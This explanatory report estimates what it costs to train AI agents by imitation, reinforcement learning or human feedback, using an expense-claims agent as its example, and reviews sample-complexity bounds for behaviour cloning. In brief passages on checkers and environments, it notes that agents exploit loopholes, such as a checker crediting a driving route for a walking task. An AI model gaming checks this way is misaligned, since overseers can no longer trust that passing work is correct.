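# What It Costs to Train an Agent by Imitation, Reinforcement Learning or Human Feedback

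## Agents, teachers and how training cost is counted

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicks in a web browser, commands to a robot arm or calls to other software. A neural network, often a large language model, usually picks the actions, and it has to be trained to pick good ones. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task and the network learns to copy the expert. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries the task itself, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In learning from human feedback, people judge or comment on what the agent did.

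The main expense differs by method. Imitation requires a skilled person's time for each demonstration. Reinforcement learning uses mostly computer time, but a badly performing agent may need an enormous number of attempts. With human feedback, each judgement takes a moment of someone's attention but conveys less than a full demonstration. The cheapest method therefore depends on who the teachers are, what they know how to do and how expensive the agent's failures are.

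### An agent that files expense claims

One example is an agent that files travel-expense claims in a company's web system. The staff it works for know what they spent and why, but they cannot program it. For each claim, the agent reads the receipts, opens a form, enters dates, amounts and account codes, attaches the documents and submits the form. This takes 30 steps, and the finished claim is either right or wrong.

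The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An *episode*, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a claim, from start to finish. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in an episode, here 30. Each step can earn a reward, and the sum of an episode's rewards is its *return*, which lies between 0 and some maximum R. For the claims agent, only the last step can earn a reward, so the return is 1 for a correct claim and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the usual goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return. When every return is 0 or 1, this is the policy with the highest success rate.

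These figures are realistic for short computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a much harder version of the OSWorld benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, reports that tasks in the original average about 30 steps and are scored pass or fail. A full expense claim can be far longer. On one task in the new benchmark, a claim for a conference trip, an agent took 493 steps across five applications, including opening an old report to find an employee number that appeared nowhere else. It scored 0.76 out of 1 because it got a per-diem location slightly wrong and left out a few attachment images. Pass/fail scoring would have given it zero, the same score as an agent that made no progress, so the new benchmark gives partial credit, with about 27 checkpoints per task. The 30-step claim used here leaves out this sort of detail to keep the arithmetic simple.

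In the theory, a learner chooses from a *policy class*, such as all the policies that one neural network can express as its weights vary. The *expert* is whoever supplies the behaviour to copy, such as an accounts clerk or a stronger model. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow the expert to be any policy, even a mediocre one, and measure the learner by how far its expected return falls short of the expert's. If the expert is a clerk who gets 95 claims in 100 right, the learner's target is 0.95.

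The expert does need to know how to use the agent's own controls, and this is harder than it looks. Given the same conference claim, the agent in *CUAWright* (2026) wrote an 18-line program to open e-mails by subject and a 12-line program to query the bank account, instead of clicking through every e-mail and bank search. A clerk who knows the expenses policy by heart probably could not have demonstrated how to write those programs.

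### What the teacher supplies

The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*. The expert records demonstrations, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. One demonstrated claim gives 30 state-action pairs. In interactive imitation, the agent acts and the expert supplies *corrections*, which are the actions the expert would have taken in the states the agent reached.

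Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on worked examples is behaviour cloning under another name. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the objective as minimising

−E[ log π(y\* | x) ],

where x is the prompt, y\* is the expert's response and π(y\* | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that response. Since a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, this amounts to raising the probability of each next token the expert actually wrote. For agents the examples are whole trajectories, which come either from people or from a stronger model, as *Aviary* (2024) explains in its work on agents for scientific tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training such models, is blunt about the limit: imitation can reach anything you can demonstrate and nothing you can only judge.

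In reinforcement learning, the teacher provides a score and no actions. A person can score the attempts, but when there are thousands, a *checker* normally does it. A checker is a program, test or model that scores an episode without a person. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses checkers for web tasks. People write a short list of criteria for each task. Some checks query the website's database, some match the addresses the agent visited, and a language model reads the trajectory when simpler checks are not enough. The task counts as a success only if every criterion is met. A checker for expense claims could similarly look up the submitted report and compare its amounts with the receipts.

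In *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) names two obstacles to this kind of training. The first is exploration, because the agent has to find a good outcome by chance before it can learn from it. The second is specification, which means knowing whether an outcome was good. A company that can't reliably tell a correct claim from a merely plausible one has the second problem however many attempts it can run.

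Feedback covers comparisons and descriptions. In a *comparison*, someone picks the better of two outputs or episodes. Preference tuning of language models uses comparisons to train the model towards the responses that people, or another model standing in for them, preferred. It is closely related to reinforcement learning from scores. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse numerical rewards and note that their main algorithms carry over readily to preferences. A *description* states in ordinary language what the agent did, and training treats it as an instruction that the episode fulfilled.

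Sorting methods by the teacher's input is more useful than sorting them by training step, because different methods can share the same step. In *expert iteration*, which *Aviary* also uses, the agent attempts tasks and is then trained by behaviour cloning on the good trajectories. This update is imitation, but when a checker selects the trajectories, nobody has demonstrated them, and the new information comes from the checker's score.

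In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021) rank the options by how much effort they require from the teacher and the learner. Demonstration requires the most effort from the teacher, who must learn to operate the agent, and the least from the learner. Scalar reward is the reverse. With description, the teacher learns nothing new and the learner's effort falls between the other two. For the teacher, the ranking counts only the effort of learning to communicate in a given medium, so it lists the effort for rewards as "none". That is accurate when the teacher simply provides a number, but it omits the work of writing a checker.

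### Labels, episodes and computation

"Ten thousand samples" might mean ten thousand labels from people or ten thousand runs of the agent. In some theory papers it means ten thousand single steps, which for the claims agent is only 333 episodes. Labels and episodes come apart differently for each method:

| Teacher's input | One label | Agent's own episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A whole claim, 30 actions | None |
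| Correction | One action | One for every 30 labels, if the expert labels each step |
| Score from a person | One number | One per label |
| Score from a checker | None | As many as training needs |
| Comparison of episodes | One choice | Two per label, or fewer if episodes serve more than once |
| Description | One statement | One per label |

Foster and colleagues measure computation separately from feedback. They count computation as the number of times an algorithm draws a response from the model, and feedback as the number of times it requests a reward. An algorithm can generate many responses and request rewards for only a few, so the two numbers may differ widely. The researchers argue that feedback is often the tighter limit, because human labels cost money and some automatic checks, such as formal verification of a proof, are slow.

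One formula holds all of this:

**total cost = set-up + sum over label types of (number of labels × price per label) + episodes × cost per episode**

Set-up covers what the developer pays for once: recording tools, instructions for annotators, a test copy of the expense system in which wrong claims do no harm, and the checker. The checker can take a lot of work to build. For each task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a coding agent wrote unit tests, two people independently completed the task, and several agents then ran it to expose loopholes. In one example from the paper, the task is to find the shortest walking route, and a checker that tests only the waypoints would give full credit to a driving route. Computation has no separate term. The cost of running the agent and learning from an attempt is part of the cost per episode, while a single training run on a fixed set of demonstrations can count as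 set-up.

An example with invented numbers shows how the costs add up. If behaviour cloning needs 3,000 dollars of set-up and 200 demonstrations at 15 dollars each, it costs 6,000 dollars. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 dollars of set-up, mostly for the checker and the test system, and 50,000 episodes at 10 cents each, it costs 15,000 dollars, with no labels. If a person paid 50 cents per episode does the scoring instead of the checker, labels alone add 25,000 dollars for the same number of episodes.

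Most open-source datasets come without an estimate of annotation cost, according to *Balancing the Budget* (2025), so its comparison of supervised and preference tuning used a range of price ratios.

### How to read a sample-complexity bound

A method's *sample complexity* is the number of labels or episodes it needs to come within a chosen error of its target. Theorists prove upper and lower bounds on this number. An upper bound guarantees that a method succeeds with at most a certain amount of data. A lower bound shows that, on some problem, every method of a given kind needs at least a certain amount.

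In their paper on behaviour cloning, Foster and colleagues give a standard example. An expert files n claims, always choosing the same action in the same state, and behaviour cloning fits a policy to the record. Let L be the average share of steps, in states the expert visits, at which the fitted policy would act differently. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≲ log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of candidate policies roughly doubles the data required. L is a rate of disagreement per step and not yet a rate of failed claims; getting from one to the other takes a further argument.

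The sign ≲ means "at most, up to an unspecified constant factor". *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) explains that O(·) also hides a constant factor, and that Õ(·) hides logarithmic factors as well. A method with a better rate can therefore perform worse than one with a worse rate at the amounts of data available in practice.

Bounds also rest on assumptions. The most common is *realizability*, which means that the policy class contains the expert, so some setting of the network's weights would reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. This can be a strong assumption. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a family of experts such that any finite policy class containing them all must be exponentially large.

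Putting numbers into such a formula does not give a realistic training budget. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 11 billion. With the hidden constant set to one, the bound would require roughly a trillion demonstrations to bring disagreement down to 1 per cent. *What Broke & Why* reports that a few thousand examples are enough for a fine-tuned model's output to start to look like them. These figures are compatible because the bound covers the worst case and does not account for starting from a pretrained network.

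*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) compared theoretical bounds on the number of training steps with the number that reinforcement learning algorithms needed in practice. It computed several published bounds for 155 small environments from common benchmarks, mostly video games and grid worlds, and ran two popular algorithms on them. For PPO, one of the two algorithms, the worst-case bound was typically wrong by a factor of about 70 billion. Another bound typically came within a factor of 20 but ranked the environments poorly, with a correlation of only 0.26 between predicted and actual difficulty. The paper's own measure ranked them much better, with a correlation of 0.81, but was still typically off by a factor of about 30.

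A bound shows how the number of claims required grows when, for example, the form doubles in length or the permitted error halves. That growth is a fair basis for comparing two methods if both bounds count the same unit under the same assumptions. But a bound is a poor guide to how many claims a clerk should record, and an unreliable guide to which of two tasks is harder.

### Teachers who cannot demonstrate

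Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) explain in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* why both standard ways to train an agent are expensive in practice. Imitation needs a teacher who understands the agent's actions and their effects, which often means an expert and sometimes special equipment, such as motion capture for a humanoid robot. Reinforcement learning avoids that expense but needs many more samples. Their main example is robots, but agents built on language models face the same problem. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, calls the manual collection of expert trajectories labour-intensive, costly and hard to scale.

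Misra and colleagues regard a reward function as easier for users to provide than demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues are less sure. They consider teachers who know their own field but may be unable to demonstrate the task or define a reward precisely, and the staff with expenses to claim fit that description. Someone back from a conference cannot write the agent's scripts or a checker for the finance system, but can see at a glance that the hotel bill has been entered under airfare, and can say so. Such labels need no special skill, but each one leaves the agent more to work out. Whether they save money depends on how many more of them the agent needs and what each one costs.

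## What each kind of label costs and who can supply it

Most of a label's price pays for somebody's time, so it depends on the hourly rate, how long the label takes and how much of the work is unusable. Hourly rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that tracks dozens of platforms, showed a median of 50 dollars an hour for AI training work on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of 35 to 150. In finance and accounting, the field closest to expense claims, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists platform medians from 18 to 180 dollars an hour. At the top of the market, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys 400 dollars an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

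Average pay also depends on which workers are counted. Angelo (2026) reports in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’* that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and grade models, claims an average of 86 dollars an hour on its platform. A guide on Mercor's site, *AI Trainer Salary*, gives 31 dollars as the national average for AI trainers in general. All these figures are workers' pay, and a developer who buys labels through a vendor also pays the vendor's margin.

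### Demonstrations

The skill a demonstrator needs depends on the agent's controls. If the agent edits text by writing regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text, the demonstrator must write them too. If it clicks at screen coordinates, the demonstrator's exact clicks must be recorded. For a humanoid robot, a person can demonstrate by moving their own body. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla was offering up to $48 an hour for people to wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets. Applicants had to be able to walk for more than seven hours a day, and Tesla wanted them to be between 5 foot 7 and 5 foot 11.

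The demonstrator must also succeed, because developers usually discard failed attempts. Together, the recordings have to cover unusual cases. Suppose one claim in 200 involves a hotel bill that two employees shared. If a clerk records 200 claims as they come in, the chance that none of them involves a shared bill is more than one in three. The company could ask for shared bills specifically if somebody had already thought of them.

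The best-documented prices for computer tasks come from AgentNet, a set of 22,625 desktop recordings averaging 18.6 steps, which Wang, Wang and colleagues collected for *OpenCUA* (2025). Their recording tool runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals and a text outline of what is on the screen, then reduces thousands of raw signals to a short list of clicks, scrolls and typed text. The annotator reviews the result, writes down the goal and submits it. More than 600 people took part, including students, crowd workers and the staff of four annotation companies, and they completed about ten tasks an hour.

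The recordings took six months and cost about 20,000 dollars, or roughly 90 cents each. A model trained on the recordings alone completed only 4.4 per cent of OSWorld tasks, so the researchers spent a further 60 cents per task to have a language model write out the reasoning behind each step. That brought the total to about 32,000 dollars, or 1.40 dollars a task.

The 90-cent figure is too low for a company to budget on. It implies pay of about 9 dollars an hour, and internal students supplied a fifth of the accepted uploads. The annotators also chose tasks in software they already knew, whereas a clerk has to cover the claims the company receives. Even so, Wang and colleagues concede that annotators may not know the most effective way to do a task, such as using shortcuts or writing a script, and in that case an agent that copies them will learn the slower way.

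Other projects report much longer times. In *CUA-Suite* (2026), each recorded task took 60 to 90 minutes, including quality checks. A team of about 70 people, mostly in India and Latin America, did the work, and the annotators all had degrees in technical fields. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates from edit logs that a person needs about three hours for an office task that ends in a finished document. At 15 dollars an hour, each demonstration would cost about 45 dollars, excluding platform fees and quality checks.

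Robot demonstrations usually come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely in real time. An hour of robot data costs far more than an hour of the operator's pay. In *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), operators spent 36 to 65 seconds on each episode, including resets and pauses, to obtain 11 to 28 seconds of data. At 50 seconds of work for 20 seconds of data, an hour of data requires 180 episodes and 2.5 hours of work. The paper assumes that collectors discard a quarter of their episodes, which raises the work to 3.3 hours, or 133 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. Supervision and quality review add 45 per cent, and post-processing adds 30 cents per episode, bringing the total to about 250 dollars.

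The researchers estimate that labour costs an average of 290 dollars per usable hour across the paper's five tasks, or 190 to 520 dollars under other assumptions. This excludes the robot, the room and the operator's training. They made this rough estimate with a language model because they had no verifiable North American quote. They did obtain a quote in China, where a full service costs about 117 dollars an hour.

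The Chinese price may be below cost. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a newsletter analysis from July 2026, puts collectors' wages at 21 to 26 yuan (3 to 4 dollars) an hour. One busy station at the robot maker AgiBot produced about 36 minutes of data a day, but the average robot in the building produced closer to seven. A humanoid robot costs about 308,000 yuan and loses value even when idle. Labour and equipment therefore cost 740 to 890 yuan per usable hour of data at the busy station's rate, and 4,000 or more at the building's average. The data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. The 4,000-yuan estimate is much less certain than the lower one because it relies on press reports and a guess about how much data the company had collected.

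Robot demonstrations take skill as well as time. *Duet* (2026) used its most experienced teleoperator, sometimes with an assistant to reset the workspace, whereas anyone could demonstrate the same kind of work alone with their own hands. For simple tasks, *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per teleoperated demonstration, including resets. Equipment is a separate expense, and one vendor's guide, *Why Real Robot Data Beats Simulation*, prices a good teleoperation station at $15,000 to $35,000.

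### Corrections

An expert who gives corrections still has to know the agent's controls, but doesn't have to complete the whole task. Collecting corrections requires an interface that pauses the agent or replays its run one step at a time.

At AgentNet's pace, a demonstrator spends about 19 seconds on each step. A corrector is likely to be slower, because they have to work out what the agent has already done. If a clerk earning 50 dollars an hour needs 30 to 60 seconds per step, each correction costs 40 to 80 cents, and correcting every step of a 30-step claim costs 12 to 25 dollars.

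Those figures could be too low for difficult tasks. The closest published time is for a related job in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where annotators labelled an agent's run step by step. They had degrees and at least six months' experience with computer-use agents, but still needed 5 to 20 hours per task, depending on its length. At 50 dollars an hour, labelling one run would cost 250 to 1,000 dollars. There was so much work that reviewers found it hard to check thoroughly.

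### Checkers and training environments

Reinforcement learning moves the cost from labels to setting up the checker and a safe place for the agent to practise. Developers call that place an *environment*, and for a web task it is often a working copy of the website.

Where a program can test the result, the checker may be a few lines of code. For most professional work it is a rubric, a list of criteria that a model or person applies to each attempt. A former copywriter describes writing rubrics in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. She and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours.

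Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy environments, for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees mostly put the price of one task with its checker at 200 to 2,000 dollars, with 20,000 possible but rare. The environment itself costs extra. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that a copy of a website often costs about 20,000 dollars and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about 300,000 dollars for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

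Much of the money goes on stopping agents from cheating, and one founder told Barber and Denain that closing the loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Building the environment is mainly software engineering. Writing good tasks depends more on knowing the field and on long experience of prompting models than on skill in machine learning. An accounts clerk knows the field but probably doesn't have long experience of prompting models.

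Barber and Denain give filing an expense report as an example of the office work for which demand is growing. At their prices, 100 practice claims with checkers would cost 20,000 to 200,000 dollars. A company with a test copy of its own expense system would save the cost of a replica. Labour can also be cheaper. Nine computer science students built the original OSWorld in about 1,800 hours, which *AgentSynth* (2025) calculates as 4.4 hours per task, or 9 to 110 dollars depending on the wage. Either way, the company pays for the tasks before the agent has learned anything, but it can reuse them to train the next model.

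### The cost of one attempt

Once the environment is built, each attempt costs only what it takes to run the agent. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this cost for large models on long tasks. They assume 500,000 tokens per attempt at 15 dollars per million, or 7.50 dollars per attempt. At 64 attempts per task, a training run costs 480 dollars per task, and using the task in five runs costs 2,400 dollars. The authors sell environments and use this figure to argue that labs should spend more on them. They projected the 500,000 tokens from a growth trend, and they say attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, or 1.50 dollars.

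A 30-step claim is much smaller. *AgentSynth* puts a screenshot at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. An agent that reads one 2,000-token screenshot and writes 500 tokens at each step would use 60,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens per attempt. That would cost 27 cents at the late-2026 rates *PyRUA-DataFarm* lists for GPT-6.1 Sol, which are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A company training a small model on its own machines could pay less, while an agent that rereads its earlier screenshots at every step would cost more.

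Attempts on a real robot are slow and expensive. The Chinese figures for labour and equipment come to between 30 cents and 2 dollars per ten-second clip. An agent practising alone doesn't need an operator, but someone usually has to put the objects back. At 48 seconds per attempt, 50,000 attempts would take one robot 667 hours. Running them in parallel would require more robots, each costing as much as the first, whereas a developer can run a thousand copies of a website at once.

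### Comparisons and ratings

People who make comparisons need to recognise good work but don't have to produce it, and they can do the job on an ordinary web page. For short texts, though, comparisons save little money. *Balancing the Budget* takes its human prices from two older papers. Kiela and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a human-written example costs $0.50 to $1.00, and Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had paid $0.67 per human comparison, so a comparison could cost more than a written example.

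Both prices are dated, and current ones for human comparisons are hard to find, but hourly rates give a rough idea. At 50 dollars an hour, a one-minute comparison costs 83 cents.

The two prices were close because writing a short answer takes about as long as reading two of them carefully. For longer tasks, producing the work takes more time than comparing two finished versions. The three-hour office document costs 45 dollars to produce. If a judge can read two versions in 15 minutes, the comparison costs 3.75 dollars at the same wage, a twelfth as much. Demonstrating a task can also require more skill than judging it, which widens the gap further. A demonstration of the claims task needs someone who knows both the expenses policy and the agent's controls, but an employee who took the trip can tell which of two finished claims is right.

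This saving depends on the judge being able to tell from the finished result whether the work was good. If the judge has to follow each of the agent's steps, the time needed rises back towards the hours that *OSWorld-Pro* reports, and judging a run can take longer than doing the task.

A rating is a score for a single output, so it takes less reading than a comparison. Raters have to use the scale in the same way, however, so professionals generally work from a rubric. Angelo reports that Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs. Ten minutes of grading at the company's average rate would cost about 14 dollars. Simple labelling can cost much less: *CrowdAgent* (2025) quotes a price of 1.5 cents per item on a Chinese crowdsourcing platform.

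### Descriptions

Misra and colleagues point out that non-experts can easily supply descriptions. For a claim with a misfiled hotel bill, the label might be "enter the hotel bill as airfare". The developer needs to give the person a recording they can follow rather than a list of 30 raw clicks.

There are few published prices for descriptions. Watching a sped-up recording of a claim and writing a sentence about it might take two minutes, which costs between $0.50 and $1.70 at wages of $15 to $50 an hour. If the company's own staff do it, there is no invoice, but it still takes their working time.

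### Labels made by models

Language models can now write examples, compare outputs and carry out many tasks, and this has changed prices more than anything else. *Balancing the Budget* used GPT-4o to make its mathematics data in February 2025, at 0.0023 dollars per example and 0.0011 dollars per comparison, hundreds of times less than the human prices. Those figures are nearly two years old, but at the late-2026 rates above, a short comparison would still cost a fraction of a cent unless the model reasons at length before answering.

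Whole episodes have become cheaper too. *AgentSynth* generated computer tasks and carried them out for about 60 cents per trajectory. *PyRUA-DataFarm* replaces the robot operator with a coding agent. A person records one episode, and the agent then builds a simulation of the scene, writes a program that performs the task in it and uses a video model to make the result look real. Episodes cost an average of 1.06 dollars each for the first 100 and 80 cents each after that, compared with 2.86 dollars for teleoperation in North America.

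The cheap generated data also worked on a real robot. Policies trained only on 100 generated episodes per task succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, against 84 for policies trained on the same amount of teleoperated data. With a new tablecloth and coloured lighting, the scores fell to 87 and 46. The low price depends on the researchers running the video model themselves, since rendering one episode through a commercial service would cost 12 to 63 dollars.

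Automated collection pays off sooner when it replaces higher-paid workers. *SUN* (2026) finds that its automated collection becomes cheaper than a human operator after 16 to 57 demonstrations, but it assumes pay of only 7.25 dollars an hour. At the 40 dollars an hour that *PyRUA-DataFarm* assumes, SUN's method would break even after fewer demonstrations.

People still have to supply what models can't. AgentNet got its actions from people and its reasoning from a model. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns videos of human hands into robot demonstrations, but it needs a few hours of teleoperated video for each new robot and can't recover how hard the hands pressed. *CrowdAgent* sends most items to models and the ambiguous ones to people.

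Someone also has to check the output. In one of the cheaper *PyRUA-DataFarm* runs, an automatic reviewer accepted five drumming episodes, but the researchers later found that four of them exceeded the robot's speed limit, which the reviewer had never tested for. A model that files practice claims could make the same kind of mistake with an unwritten expenses rule.

### Prices by label

In the table below, "estimate" marks a price that multiplies a time by an hourly wage. Prices are in US dollars.

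| Label | Skill required | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, short computer task | Knows the software | 0.90, or 1.40 with model-written reasoning | 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
| Demonstration, three-hour office task | Office skills | 45 (estimate) | 2026 | *The Hard Part Comes After Search* |
| Demonstration, robot | Practised operator | 117–290 per usable hour | 2026 | *PyRUA-DataFarm* |
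| Demonstration, short text | Can write the answer | 0.50–1.00 | 2021 | Kiela and colleagues, in *Balancing the Budget* |
| Correction, one action | Knows the task and the controls | 0.40–0.80 (estimate) | 2026 | Wage from AITraining.jobs |
| Step-by-step labels for a long run | Experienced annotator | 250–1,000 per run (estimate) | 2026 | Hours from *OSWorld-Pro*, wage from AITraining.jobs |
| Checker, with its task | Knows the field, skilled at prompting | 200–2,000 | About the start of 2026 | Barber and Denain |
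| Copy of a website or product | Software engineering | 20,000–300,000 | About the start of 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Comparison, short text | Can recognise a good answer | 0.67 | 2024 | Lee and colleagues, in *Balancing the Budget* |
| Rating, simple item | None | 0.015 | 2025 | *CrowdAgent* |
| Rating, professional work | Professional expertise | 14 (estimate) | 2026 | Wage from Angelo |
| Description | Ordinary language | 0.50–1.70 (estimate) | 2026 | Wages from *The Hard Part Comes After Search* and AITraining.jobs |
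| Model-made text example | People check samples | 0.0023 | February 2025 | *Balancing the Budget* |
| Model-made comparison | People check samples | 0.0011 | February 2025 | *Balancing the Budget* |
| Model-made computer episode | People check samples | 0.60 | 2025 | *AgentSynth* |
| Model-made robot episode | One recorded episode, then checks | 0.80–1.06 | 2026 | *PyRUA-DataFarm* |

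## How many expert demonstrations imitation needs

Behaviour cloning starts with n recorded episodes and fits one policy to all of them. It picks the policy π in the class Π that minimises the log loss

−Σᵢ Σₕ log π(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ),

where i runs over the n episodes, h runs over the H steps of each, and aₕⁱ is the expert's action in state sₕⁱ. In practice, training takes a batch of recorded steps, computes the probability the network gives to each recorded action, adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities, and repeats until the loss on held-out episodes stops falling. If the network gives the clerk's click a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

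The agent never runs during training, so its only data are the demonstrations. For years, the standard theory implied that longer tasks need more of them. A 2024 result showed that, for a large class of agents, the number needed does not have to grow with task length, but this holds only under important conditions.

### The classical bound

The older argument has two steps. The first bounds how often the clone errs in states the expert visits. Suppose the clerk always takes the same action in the same state and the policy class contains the clerk's policy. Consider some other policy in the class that would act differently on more than a share ε of the clerk's steps, and pick one step at random from each of the n recorded claims. The chance that this policy agrees with the clerk on all n steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are |Π| policies, so the chance that any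 bad one survives the test is at most |Π|e^(−εn). Setting that equal to δ gives

ε = log(|Π| / δ) / n,

which is the bound on the disagreement rate L from the start.

The second step turns wrong actions into lost return. As long as the clone agrees with the expert, its episode looks just like one of the expert's. If it disagrees on a share L of steps, the chance that it departs from the expert somewhere in H steps is at most H × L, and a departure can cost at most the whole return, R. So

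expert's return − clone's return ≤ R × H × L ≲ R × H × log(|Π| / δ) / n.

For the claims agent, R is 1, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals H and the bound grows with H squared. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) made this quadratic growth well known.

### How one mistake leads to others

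Three states are enough to show where the square comes from. Suppose the expense system has a correct form, a wrong form and a help page, and the agent can press Continue or Back. On the correct form, Continue moves the claim along and Back opens the wrong form. From the wrong form or the help page, Back returns to the correct form, while Continue switches between those two pages. The agent loses a point for each step it spends away from the correct form. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses the same penalties in its three-state examples, with an expert who takes one action in the good state and the other action everywhere else.

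The clerk never leaves the correct form, so the recordings contain hundreds of Continues and no Backs. Suppose the clone presses Back by mistake on one step in 100. It has no data for the wrong form, so it presses Continue, lands on the help page, presses Continue again and repeats the loop until the episode ends. Over 30 steps, it spends an average of about 4 in the wrong place, compared with about 0.3 for a clone that had learned to press Back there. Over 60 steps, the first clone spends nearly 15 in the wrong place, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of wasted steps. Both clones have the same 1 per cent error rate on the clerk's recordings, so testing them on held-out recordings would not reveal the difference.

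*An Invitation to Imitation*, a textbook chapter, describes the same effect in a driving game. A linear model learned from a person's driving to predict steering angles from screen images. Its errors on held-out images were close to its training errors, so it was not overfitting, but the car still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data from the driver fixed this. A small steering error would bring the car near the edge of the road, where the human driver had hardly ever been, so the model's next decision was usually worse.

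Giving the agent its own history as input can make this worse. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a driver braking at a yellow light. Someone who is braking usually goes on braking, so a network that is given its previous action can predict the recorded actions very well by repeating it, but once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

### Counting whole episodes

Foster, Block and Misra traced the extra factor of H to the classical proof, which uses one random step from each claim and ignores the other 29. Suppose a clone would get one step in 300 wrong, never more than one in the same claim. About one claim in ten then contains a step it would get wrong. Finding a disagreement would take about 300 claims if you checked one random step in each, but about ten if you checked every step. The training data contain every step, so training can rule out such a clone much sooner than the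 classical proof suggests.

The fix is to run the first step of the argument again with a whole claim as one sample. Let q be the probability that a policy departs from the clerk anywhere in a claim. A policy with q above ε matches n complete recordings with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the same count over |Π| policies gives q ≲ log(|Π| / δ) / n. Each departure costs at most R, so

expert's return − clone's return ≲ R × log(|Π| / δ) / n.

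H no longer appears. That short version covers policies that always choose a single action, whereas a neural network gives probabilities, so the argument for a network uses the log loss. Adding up the log losses over a claim's 30 steps gives minus the logarithm of the product of 30 probabilities, and that product is the probability that the policy would take the clerk's entire sequence of actions in those states. Minimising the log loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation with each whole trajectory as one sample, and a standard guarantee for maximum likelihood applies however long each sample is.

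The guarantee concerns the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's distribution over trajectories, P, and the expert's, Q:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ. With high probability this distance is of order log(|Π|) / n. If the expert is deterministic and the clone departs from it in a share q of episodes, the squared distance is at least q. A small distance therefore means few departures, and few departures mean little lost return.

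Suppose the claims agent's policy comes from a class of 2²⁰ policies, about a million, and the target gap is 0.05. The new bound is then ln(2²⁰) / 0.05 = 13.9 / 0.05, or about 280 demonstrations. The old bound is 30 times as large, about 8,300. Both figures leave out constants and the confidence term. At 15 dollars a demonstration, the totals are roughly 4,200 and 125,000 dollars. If the form doubled to 60 steps, the new bound would still be about 280 demonstrations, though each would take the clerk twice as long to record.

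Any real network can express far more than a million policies, so neither 280 nor the earlier figure of a trillion is a realistic estimate of how many demonstrations to collect. The gap is also an average over claims, so an agent could stay within 0.05 of the clerk and still get every shared hotel bill wrong if only one claim in 200 has one.

### When the length of the task still matters

The horizon can still affect either of the other two terms, R or the size of the policy class. Foster and colleagues separate the cases by whether rewards come at every step and whether the policy shares parameters across steps. In the table, c is the logarithm of the number of policies available for a single step.

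| | Only the result counts (R = 1) | Every step earns up to 1 (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | c / n | H × c / n |
| Separate parameters for each step | H × c / n | H² × c / n |

A neural network that reads the current screen and uses the same weights at every step belongs in the top row, as does a language model. If a developer instead trained 30 separate networks, one per step, each chosen from its own million policies, the logarithm of the number of policies in the whole class would be 30 times larger. The requirement would go back to 8,300 demonstrations.

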